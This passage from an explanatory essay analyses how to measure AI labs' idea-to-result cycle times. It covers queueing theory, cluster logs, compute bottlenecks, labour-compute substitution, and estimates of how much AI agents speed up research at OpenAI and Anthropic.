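This calculation assumes that recent ideas will finish at the same rate as older ones. If agents are changing that rate, the lab should compare ideas begun before it adopted agents with ideas begun after, measuring both groups at the same age. For example, it could compare the share of each group finished within four weeks of starting.

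Abandoned ideas should stay in the calculation, unlike ideas that are too recent. Suppose a lab starts 100 ideas and abandons 50 before any have finished, and 40 of the rest reach a validated result within twelve weeks. The share of ideas that reached a result in that time is 40%. If the lab dropped the abandoned ideas, it would get 40 out of 50, or 80%, because it would be treating them as if they were still on their way to a result.

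### More ideas at once, or faster ideas

A lab can also count the ideas it finishes each week. This completion rate is related to cycle time by Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961:

ideas in progress = completion rate × cycle time

A lab with 12 open ideas that finishes two a week has an average cycle time of 12 ÷ 2 = 6 weeks. If agents let it work on 36 ideas at once and finish six a week, its throughput triples, but its average cycle time is still 36 ÷ 6 = 6 weeks.

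The law holds for averages over a period in which the number of open ideas is roughly stable. The rate at which ideas leave the list must include abandoned ideas as well as validated ones. If the lab with 12 open ideas validated two and abandoned one each week, ideas would stay on its list for an average of four weeks.

Idea-to-result time gets longer if agents make ideas easier to start but no easier to finish. If the lab started six ideas a week and still finished only two, its list would grow from 12 to 36 in six weeks. Researchers would be busier and might well feel faster, but an idea added to the end of the list would then wait 18 weeks, three times as long as before.

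Throughput matters most when ideas are independent. A lab that wants to check 300 possible data sources can check them in any order, so finishing six a week instead of two cuts the total time from 150 weeks to 50. When each discovery depends on the last, cycle time matters most. A lab with a six-week cycle can complete only eight such steps in a year, however many other ideas it tests in parallel, while a lab with a three-week cycle can complete 17. If every step improved compute efficiency by 5%, eight steps would multiply it by 1.48 and 17 steps by 2.29.

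Much AI research has some of this chained structure, since each change a lab adopts becomes part of the baseline for the next. But the chain is rarely strict, because researchers can start on the next idea before they have fully validated the last one, at the risk of building on a false result.

### Accounts of faster work

The leading AI companies seem to have published no cycle times. OpenAI's September report gives counts and success rates but not how long an idea takes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic by reviewing model performance, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and by interviewing roughly 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether that evidence included any timings of ideas.

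The available evidence is a handful of accounts of individual tasks. In OpenAI's November report, a researcher says that checking an open-source evaluation tool used to take about two weeks and now takes one to several days. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, an engineer says that building something, arranging meetings about it and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could be done with Claude's help in a session of a couple of hours, with colleagues commenting during the work. For that report, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them.

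These savings are large, but neither account gives a cycle time, because each covers only one part of the process from proposal to validated result. If that process takes ten weeks and agents cut a two-week check to two days, the total time falls by 17%. It may not fall at all if the researcher used to do that check while waiting for a training run.

The Anthropic example also compares a couple of weeks that included waiting for meetings with a couple of hours spent entirely on work. Cutting the wait shortens the cycle, but it doesn't mean the engineer's work went 40 times as fast.

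People are more likely to mention their most striking successes. In a survey of its staff, Anthropic found that some spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or clean up its code. But for almost all kinds of task, respondents reported that time spent fell and output rose by more. They also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise, so there is no earlier duration to compare it with.

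One Anthropic researcher, who ran many copies of Claude on different approaches to the same problem, contrasted "getting a faster car" with "having a million horses". Running many copies raises throughput, but it shortens the time to a solution only if one copy finds it sooner than a researcher trying the approaches in turn would have. The survey predates the much stronger agents of 2026, so its figures probably understate what agents can do now.

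Developers' recollections of how much time they saved are also unreliable. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) cites a METR study in which developers believed AI tools had made them 20% more efficient, when the tools had slowed them by 19%. Reported savings can also change sharply from year to year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. The tools improved over that year, so developers may have reported smaller savings because they had begun to compare themselves with a faster norm or to notice the time they spent correcting AI output.

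### Lead time in software delivery

Software companies have measured something similar for years. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, tracks "lead time for changes", the time from when a developer commits a change to version control (the shared record of the code) until the change is running in production. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 24% reported a lead time of less than a day, 32% between a day and a week, 28% between a week and a month, and 15% more than a month.

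Lead time starts and ends with events that software can record automatically, so it is much easier to measure than the age of an idea. But it starts only after a change is written, so it stays the same if an agent writes the change in an hour instead of a week. Even in software, people disagree about when lead time starts. DORA's (2025) review of the year lists "Clarification Needed: Lead Time Starting Points" among the highlights of its community's discussions.

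In 2024, DORA estimated that every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability, meaning more releases that failed or needed unplanned repairs. In 2025, people who used AI more reported higher throughput, but instability was still higher. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gain was "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement."

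The 2025 result doesn't show that changes reached users sooner. DORA's throughput score combines lead time with how often teams deploy and how quickly they recover from failed deployments, so it can rise while lead time stays flat. The result also comes from comparing survey answers from people who use AI more with answers from people who use it less, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

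Companies that sell software-delivery tools have published data from their customers' systems that point to a gap between activity and delivery, like that of a lab that starts six ideas a week and finishes two. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* links AI coding assistants to 98% more merged pull requests (accepted code changes), but delivery across whole organisations stayed flat. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), which draws on more than 22 million automated build-and-test jobs from August 2026, finds that activity on unfinished branches of code had grown by 40% since the first quarter, but most teams were still not shipping any faster.

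The measured speedup also depends on which start and end points are used. According to Plandek's *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks* (2026), teams that had fully adopted agents cut their cycle time by 16% in six months, but their "lead time to value" by only 4%. Lead time to value usually includes the wait before anyone starts on a request. If nothing outside the cycle changed, cycle time made up only about a quarter of lead time to value.

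A badly timed comparison can also hide a gain. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a May 2026 DORA report describes productivity dipping for the first one to three months after a team adopts AI, then output climbing. A lab that measured its cycle times only during the dip could conclude that agents had slowed it down.

Software teams also differ in how much they gain from AI. In an AI pilot at Adidas, productivity rose by 20% to 30% on teams that could work independently and get fast feedback on their changes, by measures such as code changes and the speed of delivering features. Teams whose feedback was slow, because their code was tied to the company's central business systems, gained little or nothing. DORA's 2025 report cites the case as an example of AI amplifying what a team already does well. Many AI researchers are closer to the second group,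 because they often have to wait days for a training run before they can tell whether a change worked.

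## Queue wait, run time and human work

Waiting for a training run is only one of the delays in testing an idea. An attempt that fails or gives an unclear answer also has to be repeated. Once work on an idea has begun,

time from first code to result = (building + queue wait + run time + analysis), added up over every attempt, + review

Some of these parts are much easier to measure than others.

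| Part | Available records | What has no record |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Dates of code changes, logs of agents' sessions | Thinking, waiting for a colleague's answer, days spent on other projects |
| Queue wait | Submission and start times in the cluster's log | Runs that researchers held back because the queue was long |
| Run time | Start and end times in the cluster's log | Whether the run did useful work |
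| Analysis | Evaluation jobs, edit dates of write-ups | Reading, thinking and informal discussion |
| Review | Dates of the request and the approval | How much of that time anyone spent reading |
| Number of attempts | Labels on jobs, if researchers add them | Attempts that nobody linked to the idea |

Cluster logs rarely show what a job was for, so attempts are hard to count from logs alone. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a search of 500,000 logged jobs that could identify only 903 as running language models with vLLM, a common program. The log recorded how each job ended and how busy its chips were, but not which model it ran.

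Human work is harder to trace. If a researcher changes no code for three days, they may be thinking, waiting for a colleague or working on something else. A lab can measure these gaps by subtracting the recorded intervals from the total idea-to-result time, and then ask researchers about a sample of them while they still remember.

### A 20-day cycle

Suppose an idea takes 20 days in a single attempt, and agents then speed up the building and analysis. The last column shows the case where the agents also submit enough extra runs to double the queue.

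| | Before agents | With agents | With agents and a doubled queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 6 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Queue wait | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| Run time | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Analysis and review | 5 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Total | 20 days | 13 days | 18 days |
| Gain | | 1.54-fold | 1.11-fold |

Building is six times as fast, but the whole cycle is only 1.54 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who described in 1967 how the parts of a program that can't be split among processors limit the gain from adding more. If a fraction *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall gain is

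1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Human work took 11 of the 20 days, so *p* is 0.55. Agents cut it to four days, so *s* is 2.75, and the gain is 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.20) = 1.54. Even if agents eliminated human work, the queue and the run would still take nine days, so the gain cannot exceed 20/9, or about 2.2.

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the process doesn't change, which isn't true if agents lengthen the queue. With a ten-day queue, the process would still take 14 days even if building and analysis were instant, a speedup of 1.43 times.

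A mistake can also cancel the gain, because each new attempt goes back into the queue. If an agent's code has a bug that nobody notices until the run is over, repeating the run adds at least nine days. This brings the cycle to at least 22 days, longer than it took without agents. An agent that catches a bug before submission saves those nine days, which is more time than the building step originally took.

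These are calendar days, which may include few hours of work on the idea. A researcher with several projects might spend 15 hours on this one during the six days of building. If an agent saves ten of those hours but the researcher returns to the project on the same day they would have anyway, the cycle takes just as long.

### Why queues lengthen suddenly

A queue can double without anything like a doubling of the workload. In the simplest queueing model,

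mean wait = *u*/(1 − *u*) × mean run time

where *u* is the share of the cluster's capacity in use. The reason is that a new job finds an average of *u*/(1 − *u*) jobs ahead of it, including the one that is running, and each takes one more mean run time on average.

In the model, the cluster has a single slot that runs one job at a time. The table compares this with a cluster of ten such slots.

| Share of capacity in use | Mean wait with one slot | Mean wait with ten slots |
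|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 run times | 0.2 run times |
| 90% | 9 run times | 0.7 run times |
| 95% | 19 run times | 1.7 run times |

If a single slot is busy 80% of the time, the queue wait doubles when researchers submit 11% more work. At 90%, it doubles with 5% more. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

Experiment throughput can therefore improve while cycle time gets worse. If runs stay the same size, a cluster at 95% use completes 19% more of them each week than it did at 80%, but in the one-slot model each run waits almost five times as long.

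Unlike the model, most real clusters run many jobs at once, which shortens waits because one of the slots is likely to come free soon. But a job that needs every slot gets little of this benefit, since it can't start until all of them are free.

The model also assumes that run times vary moderately, following an exponential distribution. If a few jobs are extremely long, many short ones wait behind them. With one slot and run times whose standard deviation is three times their mean, the average wait is five times as long as the formula predicts.

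Another assumption is that jobs arrive independently. Garénaux and Bodin (2026), in *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, found that this was far from true on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They examined one week of jobs from October 2025 and another from March 2026. Fewer than 150 bursts, each with more than 100 identical jobs from one user, made up 50% to 60% of all jobs. For more than 40% of jobs, the wait depended closely on the job's position in its burst. The scheduler, the software that decides which job starts next, seemed to be limiting bulk submissions.

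A sweep over 50 learning rates would be such a burst. If the scheduler starts one run every ten minutes, the first starts immediately and the last after 490 minutes. The average wait per run is about four hours, but the researcher can't compare all the learning rates until the last run finishes, so the experiment's queue wait is more than eight hours. This difference could matter more if agents launch large sweeps.

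After Garénaux and Bodin removed the bursts from the October data, 37% of the remaining jobs on Jean Zay's H100 chips had waited less than 45 seconds, although more than 90% of that part of the machine was in use. The one-slot model predicts that only about 9% of jobs would start without a wait at that level of use. The expected pattern was clearer on an older group of chips, where jobs with short waits arrived when 61% of the group was in use on average, and jobs with longer waits when 89% was.

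A few people may also account for most of the queue. In each part of Jean Zay, 20% of users accounted for more than 90% of the total waiting time. Agent use at OpenAI is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users' agents run up computing bills of up to $23,000 a day. If those agents also launch the most runs, a few researchers could slow down everyone else.

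### Priorities, quotas and reserved chips

In the simplest model, jobs start in the order they arrive, but labs rarely schedule them that way. Priorities let urgent jobs go first, which mostly shifts the waiting to other jobs. Quotas limit how many chips each group can use, so a group that has reached its limit may have to wait even when other chips are free.

When some chips are reserved, a cluster's overall utilization can hide a severe shortage for other experiments. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips and a main training run uses 600 reserved ones full time, while other experiments go from using 320 of the remaining 400 to using 380. Utilization of the whole cluster rises only from 92% to 98%, but utilization of the chips open to experiments rises from 80% to 95%. In the one-slot model, that increases the experiments' wait from 4 run times to 19.

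*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's research clusters combined several of these rules. Each group had a quota, and a job that had run for two hours could lose its GPUs to a higher-priority job. About 10% of jobs on the larger cluster ended this way. In an extreme case, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times and displaced other jobs 548 times. The log of a displaced job may show a short run even though the experiment is waiting in the queue again.

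### What cluster logs show

Two of the most detailed logs are now out of date, because they come from before agents routinely launched runs. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, analysed six months of 2023 logs from Acme, a data centre at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The logs cover two clusters with 4,704 A100 chips in total. The Meta study covers 11 months in 2023 and 2024 and 4 million jobs on about 24,000 A100s.

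A newer log comes from SAKURAONE, a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 chips. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) describe how a single project used the cluster between December 2024 and March 2025 to adapt language models for medical work.

In all three logs, small jobs dominate the count and large jobs use most of the chip time.

| Cluster | Small jobs | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Kalos, one of Acme's two clusters | Evaluations: 92.9% of jobs, 0.8% of GPU time | Main training runs: 3.2% of jobs, 94.0% of GPU time |
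| Meta's larger cluster | Jobs smaller than one server: over 90% of jobs, under 10% of GPU time | Jobs on 256 or more GPUs: 66% of GPU time |
| SAKURAONE | Jobs on one server: 76.9% of jobs, 1.8% of GPU time | Jobs on 17 or more servers: 3.3% of jobs, 73.3% of GPU time |

The average wait over all jobs therefore mostly reflects the wait for small ones. It could fall even if researchers wait longer for the large run that settles whether an idea works.

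Large jobs don't always wait longest. At Acme, evaluations had the longest waits despite being the smallest and shortest jobs. The laboratory reserved most of its chips for main training runs, and researchers submitted evaluations in batches with low priority. A model could therefore start training quickly but wait much longer to be evaluated. Meta's largest runs also waited less than average, possibly because its scheduler favoured them.

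At Princeton University, the order was reversed. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a cluster of 319 A100s for ten days in autumn 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several. The cluster's heaviest users were chemists and engineers, so its waits may not be typical of an AI company.

Researchers asked for more than one GPU in only 5% of jobs, and Sheinberg and colleagues suspect that long waits discourage them from doing so. If so, the measured waits understate how much queues hold up research, because they leave out larger experiments that researchers dropped or redesigned.

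The Princeton cluster also had long queues even though average compute utilisation was only 29%, because a job keeps its chips for as long as it runs, however little it uses them. The *u* in the queueing formula is therefore the share of chips that jobs have reserved. A lab that used its compute utilisation instead could badly underestimate the wait.

Poor estimates of run time make queues worse. Only about 20% of the Princeton jobs had run times within a factor of two of what the user requested. When users request too much time, the scheduler has to find a longer gap for the job, and when they request too little, the job may stop before it finishes. Just over a third of jobs hit their time limit, though some users intended this. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest predicting run times from past jobs, which could shorten queues without new chips.

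A GPU can sit idle for much of a job's run time. Hu and colleagues examined an evaluation of a seven-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The GPU ran the model for only about half of the job. For most of the rest, it was idle while the job loaded the model, prepared the data and checked the programs the model had written. Separating these steps and spreading the work more evenly let the team complete batches of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast.

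### What failures cost

Failure rates vary widely between the logs, partly because each log classifies jobs differently. About 40% of jobs failed at Acme. On Meta's larger cluster, 60% completed and 24% stopped because the program returned an error. On SAKURAONE, 16.9% failed.

The failed jobs on SAKURAONE used only 0.3% of the GPU time, probably because most of them stopped early. But GPU time is a poor measure of how much an early failure delays a result. At Acme, half of the 620 jobs that failed because of a type error, a common coding mistake, stopped within about 20 seconds. On a cluster with a two-day queue, such a job would use almost no computing power, but the corrected version might have to wait another two days.

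Hardware failures also slow large runs. They affected 0.2% of jobs on Meta's larger cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of its GPU time. The expected time between failures was about 48 days for a job on eight GPUs and about eight hours for one on 1,024. At that rate, a four-day run on 1,024 GPUs would fail about 12 times. If each failure erased half an hour of training and restarting took ten minutes, which are typical of the values Kokolis and colleagues use, the run would take about eight hours longer.

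A cancelled job isn't necessarily a failure. Jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of the GPU time on SAKURAONE. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often set a generous limit on training length and stop the run once the model has stopped improving. A lab that counted only jobs marked "completed" would leave out many of its most important experiments.

Kokolis and colleagues combine waits, failures and restarts in one figure, the effective training time ratio. It is the time a run spends making progress divided by all the time it spends running or waiting in the queue. In the 20-day example, with no failures, the ratio is 4/9, or 44%. Doubling the queue wait lowers it to 4/14, or 29%. The ratio covers only the cluster's part of the cycle. Meta also had no reliable way to track the time lost to restarts across all its jobs, so the researchers had to assume typical values.

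### How researchers spend their time

There is much less evidence about the human part of the cycle. All eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One said that a fairly complex method would probably need five rounds of debugging. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these took relatively little dedicated time.

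The time interviewees spent running experiments depended on the size of the experiments. Those who worked directly on large experiments described running them as a significant challenge, and one kept a detailed spreadsheet of training jobs and had to consult the scheduler's documentation to submit them. Interviewees who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task.

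These interviews are also dated, and Owen didn't measure anyone's hours. Some interviewees' accounts suggested that agents able to write and debug experiments could automate half of their working time. If agents halved the 11 days of human work in the 20-day example, the cycle would take 14.5 days, making it about 1.38 times as fast.

Even that may be too optimistic if researchers learn less when they don't write the code. One interviewee argued that writing a new method yourself and keeping track of every decision helps you work out later what went wrong. Researchers who don't do this could lose some of the time they save on building to extra analysis. In the example, if analysis went back up from three days to five, the cycle would take 15 days instead of 13.

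OpenAI has since published a November report with a section on how researchers allocate their time, which the company lists among the inputs to research. Such figures can show which tasks take the most labour, but they can't be converted directly into cycle times, because a researcher who works on other projects during a five-day queue records no hours against the waiting idea.

### Technical help and monitoring

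In its September report, OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to classify the text that its coding agents produced. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Office-hours attendance and support-channel posts fell over the same period, which suggests that researchers asked people for help less often.

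The two trends are consistent with each other, and they may shorten cycle time by more than the hours of work saved. A researcher with a broken experiment might have waited days for office hours to get ten minutes of help. If an agent answers immediately, that wait disappears. Cluster logs would not have recorded the wait, but OpenAI could estimate the time saved by comparing how long researchers used to wait for a useful reply in the support channel with how long agents take to solve similar problems.

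Having an agent monitor a run shortens cycle time mainly when something breaks, because a run that goes well takes four days whether a person or an agent watches it. In the early large training runs at Acme, developers restarted failed jobs by hand, sometimes at night. After a network error, the median restart took seven minutes but the average was almost ten hours, so a few delays must have been very long. An agent could prevent some of those delays if it noticed failures at once and could fix the cause.

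Agents also create waits when they need help from people. OpenAI reports that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If an agent gets stuck at six in the evening and the researcher replies at nine the next morning, the result is delayed by 15 hours, but the cluster's log would show only that the next job arrived later.

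## When computing power rather than researcher time sets the pace

In the 20-day example, the queue and the run took nine days, so no speed-up of human work could make the cycle more than about 2.2 times as fast. Some researchers think a similar limit applies to AI research as a whole. Their argument has four steps:

1. Better methods come from experiments.
2. Experiments need computing power.
3. Labs' clusters are already full.
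4. Faster researchers therefore can't speed up progress much.

In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) responds to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. O'Shei argues that faster engineers can write and debug code in hours instead of days but still need cluster time to test their ideas, so the bottleneck shifts to hardware.

If the argument is right, the number of experiments per researcher mostly measures how much computing power each researcher has:

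experiments per researcher = GPU-hours per researcher ÷ GPU-hours per experiment

When a cluster is full and the staff is fixed, GPU-hours per researcher can't rise, so agents can increase the number of experiments only by making them smaller. In the invented lab, researchers used 13,800 GPU-hours each per week both before and after they adopted agents, but the average experiment shrank from 1,380 GPU-hours to about 350.

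### Whether progress needs large experiments

In March 2024, Forethought asked five researchers to imagine a 900-fold increase in research labour. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on progress. One said such a workforce could improve many things, including model architecture, data selection and optimisers, but that testing the improvements would still take computing power.

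Some useful work needs much less computing power. One interviewee mentioned better prompts, scaffolding (software around a model that helps it carry out tasks) and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). They thought a shortage of talent limited fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips did. This may be less true now that labs also use many chips for reinforcement learning.

Researchers can also test more ideas in small runs. The interviewees disagreed about how much time this would save in the experimental part of a project.

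| Researcher | Gain from using smaller experiments wherever possible | Overall progress with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% faster | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 years |
| 2 | More than from removing all bugs | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 10 times as fast | 60 years' worth in 3 years |
| 4 | "Massively speeds things up" | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | 15% to 20% faster | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 years |

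The disagreement is partly about whether small runs predict large ones. One interviewee cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models might have dropped it.

Fewer bugs and better-designed experiments would also get more out of the same chips, though the interviewees disagreed widely about how much. One suspected that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest. If AI systems could recognise those in advance, a lab could learn much more without adding chips.

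### Whether clusters are full

One interviewee said in 2024 that experiments were already waiting for computing power. More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which restricted its own research twice in the summer of 2026, with different results.

Within a week of the August 7 restrictions, research on other models was using most of the chips freed from Astra-class work. A lab can reassign chips that quickly only if it has other work ready to run, which suggests that computing power was scarce.

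After the restrictions of July 20, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reconfigured their workflows to run in a more secure environment. The shutdown and the new rules caused the fall, but the time people took to adapt seems to have prolonged it, so chips were not the only constraint for at least that kind of research.

Neither episode shows how valuable the replacement work was. The cluster would have looked just as busy in August if researchers filled it with experiments they had previously thought not worth running.

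A full cluster limits research only until the lab gets more chips or takes some from other uses, such as serving customers. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. AI agents also need chips, so a lab that runs more agents may have fewer chips left for experiments. Forethought avoided this problem in its scenario by assuming that the company had enough extra computing power to run its AI workforce.

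### How well labour can replace computing power

If researchers can use extra time to choose better experiments or design ones that need less computing power, progress can speed up even on a fixed number of chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, assuming the lab minimises its costs.

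Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing power. The lab would use four times as much computing power per researcher if the elasticity of substitution between the two were 2, but only 41% more if it were 0.5, because computing power would then be a poor replacement for researchers. Economists call inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

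A production function gives the output that a lab gets from its inputs. The constant-elasticity version is

output = [*a* × *K*ʳ + (1 − *a*) × *L*ʳ]^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/elasticity

*K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, including the work of agents, each measured relative to its starting level. The share *a* sets how much computing power matters at the start. When the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes *K*ᵃ × *L*¹⁻ᵃ, known as the Cobb-Douglas function.

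The table shows what happens to output if the two inputs start with equal shares and only labour increases.

| Elasticity | Labour rises 10-fold | Labour rises 100-fold | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |

Any elasticity below 1 limits how much labour alone can raise output, but the limit may be very high. Without more chips, a lab could at most double its output at an elasticity of 0.5, but could increase it up to 16-fold at 0.8. So even if labour and computing power are complements, faster researchers might still speed up progress a lot.

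Forethought summarised its interviewees' estimates as a 2- to 20-fold increase in the overall pace. If labour and computing power have equal shares, a 900-fold increase in labour would produce a twofold gain at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a 20-fold gain at about 0.93. The interviewees therefore seem to have thought of the two as complements, but they disagreed about how strongly. Coordination and code review could also explain part of the shortfall from 900-fold, since one interviewee expected a huge workforce to lose time to both.

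### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company's staff, wages, computing power and the price of that computing power in one year.

Two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power lead to opposite conclusions. The elasticity was 2.58 when computing power was measured in arithmetic operations, which means labour could easily replace it. It was −0.10 when computing power was measured by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would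 mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

The two estimates differ because they are based on opposite price trends. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. When buyers spend a larger share on something as its price falls, they are substituting it for something else. But models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near full size rose faster than wages. By this measure, the companies spent a larger share on something that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

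If labour rose tenfold while computing power stayed fixed, and the two had equal shares, output would rise to 4.6 times its original level with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, but would not rise with an elasticity of zero.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the companies' training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it drastically. The second depends on a crude assumption that research always used a third as much computing power as training, which Whitfill and Wu made because the companies don't publish the research figure. This makes the number of near-full-size experiments the same for every company and year, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure.

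The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year suggests a very different split, with only about a tenth of research and development computing going to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the ratio stayed the same over time, but it could if the ratio changed.

The first estimate also varies with the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies that labour and computing power are complements rather than substitutes. At 0.89, ten times the labour would produce about 2.9 times the output. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

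Some newer models of AI progress leave out the limits that computing power places on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that computing power for experiments may be a strong complement to labour, but models only how AI labour replaces human labour. Cunningham and colleagues include possible shortages of computing power for both experiments and training, as well as shortages of human labour and data.

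### What eight times as much code implies

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa used the same kind of function, with code and all other research work as the inputs, to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. He based the estimate on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI had sped up nothing else. With an elasticity of 1, the researchers' total output would have risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. Changing the elasticity barely affects this result.

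| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Overall speed-up of a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers should spend less time coding as it gets faster, so producing eight times as much code would require each hour of coding to become far more productive. If code is a good substitute, they should spend more time coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output rises about eightfold.

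Kwa also considered that AI might speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66 times.

The calculation depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold rise in output shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the rise than that, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output still rose to eight times the old level in the second quarter of 2026.

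Researchers may also be writing code they barely need. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks. And they may spend more time coding because it has become more fun, contrary to the model's assumption that they divide their time to get the most research done.

The effects of these problems multiply. If code had become 1.5 times as long and half of it were useless, an eightfold rise in code would amount to 2.7 times as much useful code, and the square-root rule would give a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Kwa thinks a speed-up below 2 times is unlikely, partly because AI probably helps with other work too, and calls 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR disagree.

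Even if Kwa is right, a researcher who works 2.83 times as fast doesn't make research 2.83 times as fast. To include computing power, Kwa used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = labour speed-up⁰·⁵⁵ × increase in computing power⁰·⁴⁵

With no extra computing power, research becomes 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace of research, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as fast. This could explain how researchers more than doubled their output even though AI, as Anthropic stated in April 2026, was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

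METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a randomised trial, avoids the problem of valuing code. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This figure is a comparison between two models, rather than between AI and no AI, and it is based on human working time. If the same speed-up applied to all research labour, Greenblatt's formula would give a 1.4-fold increase in the pace of research.

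### Extra chips and credit for the speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction, from the pace of progress to researchers' productivity. Cotra is at METR but didn't work on its assessment of Anthropic.

Capabilities depend on both better methods and larger training runs. To double the rate of overall progress through better methods alone, methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of Cotra's range, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times today because the easiest improvements have already been found.

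That is close to the 12-fold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff informally report, so their reports and an assessment that progress has doubled could both be right.

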